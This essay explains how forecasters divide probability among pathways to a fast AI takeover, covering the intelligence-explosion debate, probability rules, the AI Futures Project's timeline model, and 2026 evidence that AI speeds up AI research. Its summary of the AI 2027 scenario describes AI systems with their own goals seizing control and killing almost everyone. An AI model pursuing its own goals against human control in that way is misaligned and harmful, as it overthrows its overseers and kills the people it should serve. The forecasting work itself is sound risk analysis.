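# How forecasters divide probability among pathways to a fast AI takeover

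## The pathways to a fast takeover and the rules for dividing probability

A fast AI takeover, informally called "foom", is an event in which AI systems gain decisive control of the world that people can no longer take back, within months or at most a few years after a sharp rise in the systems' capabilities. None has happened, so forecasters have to estimate its probability from arguments, trends and models, and they disagree about the route as well as the odds. Some routes involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people. This section uses working names for three pathways. In "AGI soon", AGI arrives within a few years and speeds up its own development. In "AGI hard", AGI proves hard to build, arrives late, and then advances suddenly. In "non-AGI takeover", people lose control to systems that are not general, such as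 programs that persuade extremely well.

Adding up the percentages for the pathways is harder than assigning them, because the total depends on whether the pathways overlap. In their everyday meanings they do, partly because the arguments behind them began with a single question, how quickly a machine could improve itself, and only later split into questions about dates, speeds and kinds of system.

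### From the intelligence explosion to the takeoff debate

The statistician Irving John Good (1959) described an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He imagined people using a good enough machine to design a better one, after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

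Later writers usually quote the version of the argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The failed forecast suggests he underestimated how hard the machine would be to build, but it barely weakens his argument about what would happen afterwards.

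The argument gives a direction but no speed. Suppose each round of redesign brings a similar gain, the first round takes a time t, and every later round takes r times as long as the one before it. If r is below 1, all the rounds together take

t + rt + r²t + … = t / (1 − r),

so with a first round of one year and r = ½ the whole series would be over in two years, unless it ran into physical limits first. With r = 1 there is one improvement a year indefinitely. With r above 1 progress slows down. Nearly everything in the later dispute comes down to a quantity like r, and Good's definition offers no way to estimate it.

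The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could rapidly improve itself in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that evolution produced animals but they did not redesign evolution, and that science has transformed almost everything except the human brain. An AI able to rewrite its own design, by contrast, would improve the very system making the improvements. He illustrated this feedback with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the distance travelled grows linearly (dx/dt = k), but if the speed is proportional to the distance already travelled (dx/dt = kx), the distance grows exponentially. He expected a threshold below which an AI would be too weak to improve itself much and would stay roughly where it was, and above which its abilities would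 grow rapidly.

Hanson thought there was little core argument. As he understood it, a single AI would go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. He put this at over twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or sixty doublings, which works out to one every 2.8 hours. He pointed out that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually steady exponential growth with rare jumps. So a "foom", as this kind of rapid growth is called, needs a feedback loop far stronger than everything that damps it. Yudkowsky did not accept the figures. He expected an AI to take some number of years to reach the critical point, then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build nanotechnology, and to improve further after that. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson answered that if such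 an AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. This is a good reason to include a duration in the definition of a fast takeover, since the duration is how long people have to respond.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then took over the gradualist side from Hanson. By "takeoff" these writers mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano expected a slow takeoff and proposed testing this by whether world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Even this slow takeoff would far outpace ordinary growth, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At the 3% a year that Christiano uses as the ordinary rate, doubling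 takes about 23 years.

Christiano's basic reason for expecting a gradual takeoff is that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already have transformed the world. He also argues from the profits that a slightly weaker system would earn. The obvious counterexample is the jump from chimpanzees to humans, because their brains are similar but humans have had a far greater effect on the planet. He answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make every system useful.

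In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would matter much, arguing that a precursor with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the impact. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where small differences in the multiplication factor (the number of new neutrons per neutron in each generation) matter enormously when the factor is close to 1. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 1.001 multiplies the neutrons about 22,000-fold, while a factor of 0.999 cuts them to about one in 22,000. The comparison doesn't show whether AI research behaves like a pile, or whether AI would stay near the threshold for days or for a decade. The chimpanzee case is evidence that small design changes can have huge effects, but it is only one case, and Christiano's explanation of it is reasonable. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano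 still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) bases a more recent form of the argument on the growth of research effort, rather than on a machine that rewrites its own code. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the two are comparable, overall research effort grows at roughly the AI rate, which they think would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They count AI takeover as one of many dangers in such a decade, alongside new weapons and humans seizing power with the help of AI. An intelligence explosion and a takeover are therefore separate events that need separate forecasts.

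### Why the pathway names overlap

"AGI soon" is a claim about when AGI arrives. "AGI hard" is a claim about how difficult AGI is to build and, as usually described, also about speed, since AGI arrives late and change is then fast. "Non-AGI takeover" concerns what kind of system is involved and whether a takeover requires AGI at all. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, so the same future can fit two of the labels.

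The categories "soon," "hard" and "non-AGI takeover" can overlap. If persuasion systems gain control of several major governments in 2029 and somebody builds AGI in 2030, a non-AGI takeover has happened in a world where AGI came soon. If AGI keeps failing to appear and people lose control in 2040 to narrow systems that run power grids and weapons, AGI was hard and the takeover happened without it. AGI could also be both hard and soon, if it needs new ideas but a very large research effort finds them quickly enough to build it by 2030. The categories also leave gaps. If AGI is easy but governments hold it back until 2034, neither "soon" nor "hard" naturally describes it.

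When AGI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be are different questions, but their answers are connected. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay on a position it attributes to OpenAI's Sam Altman, includes the claim that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early than if it comes late. Christiano also links slow takeoff to earlier change, because if weaker systems have large effects before AGI exists, AI transforms the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is sooner only relative to the date of superintelligence, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, measured from the present.

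Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, complained that people will predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean that AGI is a long way off. A forecaster who reads the term that way will assign probability to the wrong pathway.

"Fast" is no more settled. AI Impacts, a research group, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, on which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. On *AI Takeoff*, a reference page of the forum LessWrong, a "hard" takeoff can last months. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate by one standard and hard by the other. Christiano's test does not measure the length of the takeoff directly, because it compares doublings of output, and it gives odd results for the future that Yudkowsky thought most likely, in which growth stays at about 5% a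 year until an AI abruptly kills everyone. In that future no doubling comes early enough to count, unless one treats whatever the AI then does with the solar system as economic output. (Yudkowsky was willing to.)

### Five outcomes that exclude one another

The remedy is a partition, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so that their probabilities sum to 1. A fast takeover is a non-AGI takeover if AGI did not exist when people lost control, even if someone builds AGI later. If AGI did exist, the event is AGI soon if AGI had arrived by the end of 2031, and AGI hard if it arrived later. The other two outcomes are a slow takeover, in which AI systems gain control without a sharp rise in capability or only many years after one, and no takeover. "No takeover" means little without a closing date, which in the table is the end of 2050.

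| Outcome by the end of 2050 | Did AGI exist when people lost control? | Had AGI arrived by the end of 2031? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | Yes | Yes |
| AGI hard | Yes | No |
| Non-AGI takeover | No | Does not matter |
| Slow takeover | Either | Does not matter |
| No takeover | People kept control | Does not matter |

Under these rules, the persuasion systems of 2029 belong to the non-AGI pathway even though AGI follows a year later, and so do the grid and weapons systems of 2040. However, the pathway names describe some cases badly. "AGI hard" includes every fast takeover by an AGI that arrived after 2031, even one that came late because of a law or a war rather than because it needed new ideas or far more resources. "AGI soon" includes a takeover by an AGI that arrives in 2031, stays under control for fourteen years, and then improves sharply and seizes power.

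The 2031 cutoff is a convention. Moving it to 2033 would shift probability from "AGI hard" to "AGI soon" without changing the total. Changing the definition of AGI has a similar effect, so two forecasters who expect exactly the same events could report different pathways. MacAskill and Moorhouse define AGI as AI that performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They also cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "general AI system", which must pass robotics tests and a two-hour adversarial Turing test; in February 2025 the community forecast for that was mid-2030. If a system that excelled at office work but failed at robotics took control, that would be a takeover by AGI under the percentile definition, but a takeover without AGI under a definition that includes robotics.

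A partition does not determine the probabilities either. Five outcomes do not get 20% each just because there are five of them. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky illustrated this mistake with a man who put his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not. Yudkowsky's own argument about speed shows how much can depend on the choice of scale. An AI running on two-gigahertz processors performs about 10¹⁵ serial operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. That gap is narrow on a scale of powers of ten, so he argued that any foom would probably take less than a week or more than a century, though he called this a "pretty naive version" of the story. The same gap is very wide on a scale of years, and mathematics alone does not determine which scale to spread probability evenly over. The boundary between fast and slow takeover falls inside that gap, so a forecaster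 who wants to place it has to argue from how AI development works.

### The rules

Write P(A) for the probability of A. The conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true. When A, B and C exclude one another, their probabilities add:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C).

When two events can both happen, adding them counts the shared futures twice, so one has to subtract those futures once. This is inclusion–exclusion:

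P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

With three events the pairwise overlaps come off and the triple overlap goes back on, because the subtraction has removed it once too often:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C).

A story with several steps calls for the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

In this example, A is the arrival of AGI, B is an intelligence explosion and C is people losing control. With invented values of 60% for P(A), 50% for P(B | A) and 30% for P(C | A, B), the probability that all three happen is 9%. Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so the 30% is the chance of losing control once AGI exists and an explosion is under way. Using the general chance of losing control instead would give a wrong answer. Multiplying P(A) × P(B) × P(C) is correct if the events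 are independent, meaning that learning about some of them doesn't change the probability of the others, but the steps in a story about AI are rarely independent.

Sometimes the chance of a takeover T depends on which of several situations comes about. If B₁, B₂ and B₃ form a partition, the law of total probability combines them:

P(T) = P(T | B₁) P(B₁) + P(T | B₂) P(B₂) + P(T | B₃) P(B₃).

Often a forecaster publishes the separate probabilities and nothing about how they depend on one another. Even then the answer has limits:

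max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

The probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one. If their probabilities are 70% and 60%, the probability that both happen is at least 30%, because otherwise the probability that at least one happens would exceed 100%. If three steps each have a probability of 80%, the probability that all three happen can be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and it is 51% if the steps are independent.

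The same caution applies to a list of alternatives. Yudkowsky offered several arguments for a hard takeoff, including that self-improvement feeds on itself, that returns do not diminish around the human level, and that an AI can suddenly acquire far more hardware. He described them as "to some extent disjunctive", meaning that a hard takeoff might follow from one of them alone. If three such arguments each have a 30% chance of holding, the probability that at least one holds is 30% if they all hold or all fail together, 66% if they are independent, and 90% if no two can hold at once. Adding arguments raises this probability only to the extent that they can hold when the others fail, and arguments that all depend on the same view of intelligence are likely to fail together.

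### Sixteen, five and two per cent

Suppose a forecaster gives 16% to AGI soon, 5% to AGI hard and 2% to a non-AGI takeover, all by the end of 2050. The figures are invented. If they refer to the partition, the pathways exclude one another and the total probability of a fast takeover is

16% + 5% + 2% = 23%.

The remaining 77% covers slow takeover and no takeover, in proportions that the three numbers leave open.

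If the forecaster had the everyday meanings in mind, the total could be lower. For independent events the quickest method is to work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1:

1 − (0.84 × 0.95 × 0.98) = 21.8%.

Inclusion–exclusion gives the same result, with pairwise overlaps of 0.8%, 0.32% and 0.1% and a triple overlap of 0.016%. If the pathways overlap completely, so that every future counted in the 5% or the 2% is also counted in the 16%, the total is only 16%. The bounds on the total are therefore 16% and 23%.

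The 21.8% figure assumes that the three pathways are independent. That assumption is wrong for the partition, because if one of several mutually exclusive outcomes happens, the others do not. For the everyday meanings, the assumption would need a separate defence, since one belief about how AI develops may well have shaped all three numbers. It is better to ask the forecaster where the overlapping futures belong than to choose 21.8% as a compromise. If half of the 2% turns out to be futures already counted in the 16%, the total is 22%.

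Each figure also hides a conditional probability. Here is one way to arrive at the same numbers. Let there be a 40% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2031 with people still in control, a 50% chance that it does so between 2032 and 2050, and a 10% chance that neither happens. Let the chance of a fast takeover in these cases be 40%, 10% and 20%. Then

0.40 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.16 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.23.

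But 16% is also 80% × 20%, or 20% × 80%. Two forecasters with those views would give the same number today, but once AGI arrived, the first would put the chance of a fast takeover at 20% and the second at 80%.

A pathway's share is its probability divided by the total probability of a fast takeover. Here the shares are 16/23, 5/23 and 2/23, or about 70%, 22% and 9% (rounding makes them add up to 101%). A share is a conditional probability, the chance that a fast takeover came by that pathway, given that there was one. It says nothing about how likely the takeover is. Divide all three figures by ten, to 1.6%, 0.5% and 0.2%, and the total falls to 2.3% while every share stays the same. Multiply them by four and the total is 92%, again with the same shares. The common factor cancels:

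(c × 16) / (c × 23) = 16/23.

So a forecaster who says that 70% of the danger lies in AGI soon may think a fast takeover very unlikely or nearly certain.

A pathway's share of the total can rise even as the total probability of a fast takeover falls. This would happen with the 40/50/10 figures if 2031 ended with no AGI and people still in control, assuming that any non-AGI takeover would come after that year. AGI soon would drop to zero. The remaining futures had a combined probability of 60%, so dividing by 0.6 would raise AGI hard from 5% to about 8.3% and the non-AGI pathway from 2% to about 3.3%. AGI hard's share would rise from 22% to 71%, while the total would fall by about half, from 23% to 11.7%.

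## AGI soon: the AI Futures Project's model of timelines and takeoff

The probability of the "AGI soon" pathway depends on the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2031 and the chance that a fast takeover then follows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built a model of the first and part of the second. The model estimates when AI will be able to do all the work of AI research and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. It does not estimate whether such systems would then seize control.

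### The scenario that came first

The group first presented its views as a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. Co-author Eli Lifland retold the plot on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, comes close to automating all coding in early 2027, and reaches superintelligence about a year later. In the ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought more likely, AI systems with their own goals effectively control everything by 2030 and then kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. This only just counts as a fast takeover, because two or three years pass between the intelligence explosion and the loss of control.

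The title of AI 2027 misled some readers. The AI Futures Project's forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving) were later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

### Milestones and stages

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, replaced the calculations behind the story. It tracks five milestones.

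| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do all of the company's AI research, with judgment as good as its best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the best researcher by twice the margin by which the best exceeds the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
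| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model measures the margins in standard deviations. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is nine above the median. TED-AI is the closest of the five to AGI, and the AI Futures Project uses it as a stand-in for AGI in its charts. An Automated Coder isn't AGI, so its date is earlier than the AGI date that separates "AGI soon" from "AGI hard".

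The first stage of the model runs up to the Automated Coder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures each new system's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks it can complete with a given reliability, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. The horizon has been growing roughly exponentially. The AI Futures Project extends this trend and guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need, which gives a date. It then moves the date later because growth in computing power and staff may slow down, and earlier because AI will help in the meantime. The project also thinks the horizon should grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in a finite time.

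In the second stage the important skill is research taste, which means choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but computing power soon limits how many it can run. Better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment, so it still helps once faster coding makes little difference. Research makes software more efficient, which raises "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Higher effective compute makes the AI better at both coding and taste, and the better AI then does more of the research. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

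In the third stage AI does all the research, and the outcome depends on whether its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether each round of improvement takes less time than the last, which the model estimates. With Lifland's median inputs and only taste improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the one before. Better taste alone therefore doesn't produce an explosion, although growing computing power may still lead to superintelligence. But in 38% of the model's runs the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the older model behind *AI 2027*, where each took roughly 70% as long as the one before.

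### From guesses to a distribution

Those percentages come from sampling. Each author gives every uncertain input a range of values. A computer draws one value for each input, simulates the future once, records when each milestone arrives, and repeats the process with new values. If AC arrives before 2030 in 40% of the runs, the model's probability of that is 40%. Each run also gives a takeoff length, which is the time between AC and ASI. Some takeoffs last months, and in other runs the explosion slows down and superintelligence doesn't arrive until there is more hardware.

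In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a 26% chance that getting from an automated coder to artificial superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A year of superhuman research might be enough for these effects to matter.

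The AI Futures Project writes that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses, so a distribution like this is less empirical than it looks. Sampling usefully shows what the guesses imply when combined, but a thousand runs add no evidence beyond what went into the input ranges.

### One model, two dates

In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was mid-2032. Different inputs to the model explain less than half of the gap. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median was late 2030, about a year later than with Kokotajlo's. Lifland added a year and a half by judgment, partly for shortages of training data but mostly for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Lifland had also distrusted the previous model's date of December 2028 and said 2030 instead, which by late 2025 looked more accurate. Kokotajlo, whose intuition was that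 AC could not be more than five years away, kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides, leaving a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050.

Kokotajlo and Lifland do use different inputs. By April 2026 Kokotajlo thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5. In August Kokotajlo's value for how quickly AI's research taste improves was 3, and Lifland's was 2.3. This value matters most after AC, so it affects takeoff more than it affects when AC arrives. The assumed shape of the time-horizon trend matters even more. When Kokotajlo replaced the upward-bending trend with a plain exponential and changed nothing else, the date for AC became five years later, 2034.

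### How the forecasts moved

The headline milestone has changed twice, so the medians below are not strictly comparable. A superhuman coder is somewhat harder to achieve than an automated coder (AC), and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) comes later than either.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
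| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecasts first moved later, mostly because of corrections to the model. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model's date for the superhuman coder was January 2027, and the new model's was December 2031. About two of those five years came from modelling a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, accounting for the computing power that experiments need added another, and revised estimates of other inputs added the rest.

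The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) next moved the medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. It cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the performance of new systems, above all Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI developer Anthropic. Kokotajlo was impressed enough to lower his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need from three years of human work to one.

In August the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate when the AC will arrive. One uses company revenue, and the other uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. For the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20. That part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a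 date of spring 2028. All three methods produced similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs for all of them and admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed.

In August, the model began to allow for the time needed to retrain an AI before it benefits from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts also became conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down has to lower them before using them in a partition. Assuming this fast development, Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, gave a 60% chance of AC by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, adjusting down from the model's 70% and nearly 90%.

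The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a SAR in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts can hold only if the two milestones are just months apart in many of the futures they have in mind.

Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the model with Kokotajlo's inputs had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters kept the model and discarded the runs that did not match. In the remaining runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering the runs this way assumes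 that the world is on one of the model's rare fast paths, but the model could equally be wrong, and the forecasters list several ways it might be without settling on one. The result also depends heavily on how each forecaster drew the tails of the inputs, where there is least data, because it rests on the most extreme 4% of runs.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the report seriously but did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not by much.

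### Why early and fast go together

In the model, arrival dates and takeoff speeds are linked. An input that makes AI more useful to researchers shortens both the wait for AC and the takeoff that follows. The inputs are also sampled so that runs with faster improvement in coding ability tend to have faster improvement in research taste.

The AI Futures Project published one figure for the strength of the connection. Among runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten more sharply than in the *AI 2027* model, compared with about 17% of all runs. By Bayes' rule, runs with such a strong feedback loop are about twice as likely as the average run to produce the coder in 2027.

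Some invented numbers show how a correlation between AGI's arrival date and takeoff speed affects the pathways. Suppose AGI arrives by the end of 2031 in half of all runs, and 30% of all runs have a fast takeoff. If speed is independent of date, 15% of runs are early and fast and 15% are late and fast. If the chance of a fast takeoff is instead 40% after an early arrival and 20% after a late one, 20% of runs are early and fast and 10% are late and fast. The early pathway's share of fast takeoffs rises from half to two-thirds, while the total stays at 30%. So this correlation alone can lead a forecaster to put most of the danger in AGI soon.

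Kokotajlo is not sure that the model's correlation between AGI timelines and takeoff speed is real. In December 2025 he suggested that takeoff might be extremely fast if AGI comes late, because vast computing power will be available by then and the first methods that work will probably use it inefficiently, leaving room for sudden gains. That would reverse the figures to 10% and 20%. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so there are no data to settle the disagreement, and the AI Futures Project built part of the correlation into its model.

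The filtered November forecasts rely on this correlation too. Discarding every run with slow early automation leaves runs that also tend to have fast takeoffs. Evidence that AI is speeding up research today therefore raises the chances of both early AGI and a fast takeoff. A forecaster who updated the two probabilities separately and multiplied them as if they were independent would underestimate the chance of both happening.

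### A model in which automation is never complete

Thomas Kwa of METR thought that the AI Futures Model was too complicated and too sensitive to time horizons. It has 33 parameters, and changing the single one that governs whether the horizon curve bends upwards could move AC from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Kwa's alternative, which has eight. Its core is two equations:

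S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is its rate of improvement. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining task, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how much harder each further improvement becomes. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

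The S-shaped curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so some work is always left for people. Kwa deliberately made this and several other assumptions conservative. The model does not let the horizon trend bend upward, treat research taste separately, or let finished tasks make up for unfinished ones. Even so, AI does 99% of AI research by 2032 in the median run. In most runs, software is at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035 and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

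Kwa's model shows that the prediction of early automation does not depend on the most disputed parts of the larger AI Futures Model. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because Kwa spent only about 15 hours on it and took the parameter values largely from other timelines models and from asking around. Kwa also could not test the model against the past, when AI was doing very little of the research. Because the model leaves out research taste, it cannot produce the accelerating doublings of the AI Futures Model's third stage, so a forecaster who accepts it still needs a separate argument for a fast takeoff.

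If AGI is defined as 99% automation, more than half of this model's futures fall under AGI hard, although with steady growth, automation reaches 99% only a few months after the cutoff.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, relies more on close observation of what AI systems can do than on equations. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that correcting an error led Greenblatt to expect faster progress in 2026. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks with results that are cheap and easy to check to be 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was around 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it was between a third and half as long as on METR's. Greenblatt's view of when AI research becomes fully automatic therefore depends on how much of that research a machine can check,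 and neither model separates such work from the rest.

### Whether the loop has begun

All of these forecasts assume that AI speeds up AI research, and in 2026 people began to measure whether it does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved more forecasts than any other measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many benchmarks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would account for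 a factor of about 1.7, the same figure that the AI Futures Project used.

Both numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including systems from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The 80% is a judgment, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR did rule out one rival explanation for the acceleration, faster growth in training compute. Employees who used the best internal system reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Previous METR research found that people overestimate how much AI helps them, but even if the 12 is accurate, overall progress could speed up much less if experiments have to wait for computing power.

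Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

The report changed minds well beyond the AI Futures Project. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, the main defender of a slow takeoff in the earlier debate, as seeing a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The article also notes that these forecasters belong to a small circle and that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. If several of them shorten their timelines after reading the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond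 the report itself.

The evidence from Google conflicts. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview that The News International published on 29 November. The blog post *2027* by therandomarchivist collects similar remarks from October by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and by Sundar Pichai, who told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. Companies have reasons to tell investors this, so DeepMind's October measurement deserves more weight than the remarks. Both could still be true if ideas are getting harder to find, because AI could then do a growing share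 of the work while progress only kept its previous pace.

The trend changes most sharply in OpenAI's data, though the cause is unclear. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported how well its models predict text after pretraining, before the later training that turns them into useful assistants. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the prediction error of the 13 models. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

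A feedback loop would produce a bend like that, but so would a backlog of human research. On the forum LessWrong, gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up this phase of training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. In a footnote reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributed the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape might be an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz considered possible but unlikely in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Broader indexes of capability show no matching break. METR has suggested that this is because systems differ in how well they use longer outputs, but it offers this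 only as a hypothesis, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) explains. The loss data are good evidence that progress at OpenAI got faster in 2026, but only weak evidence that AI was the reason.

The forecasts may also overrate how well AI performs at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. This fits Greenblatt's finding that AI does worse on ordinary company tasks than on benchmarks. AI could still be speeding up research at Anthropic, since it can help a good deal while failing at many long tasks. But a SAR has to be able to do all of the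 remaining tasks, and these data are evidence against assuming that AI will master them as quickly as it did the benchmarks. The filtered model, which relies on the fastest 4% of runs, has a median SAR date of February 2027, so it will soon be clear whether relying on those runs was justified.

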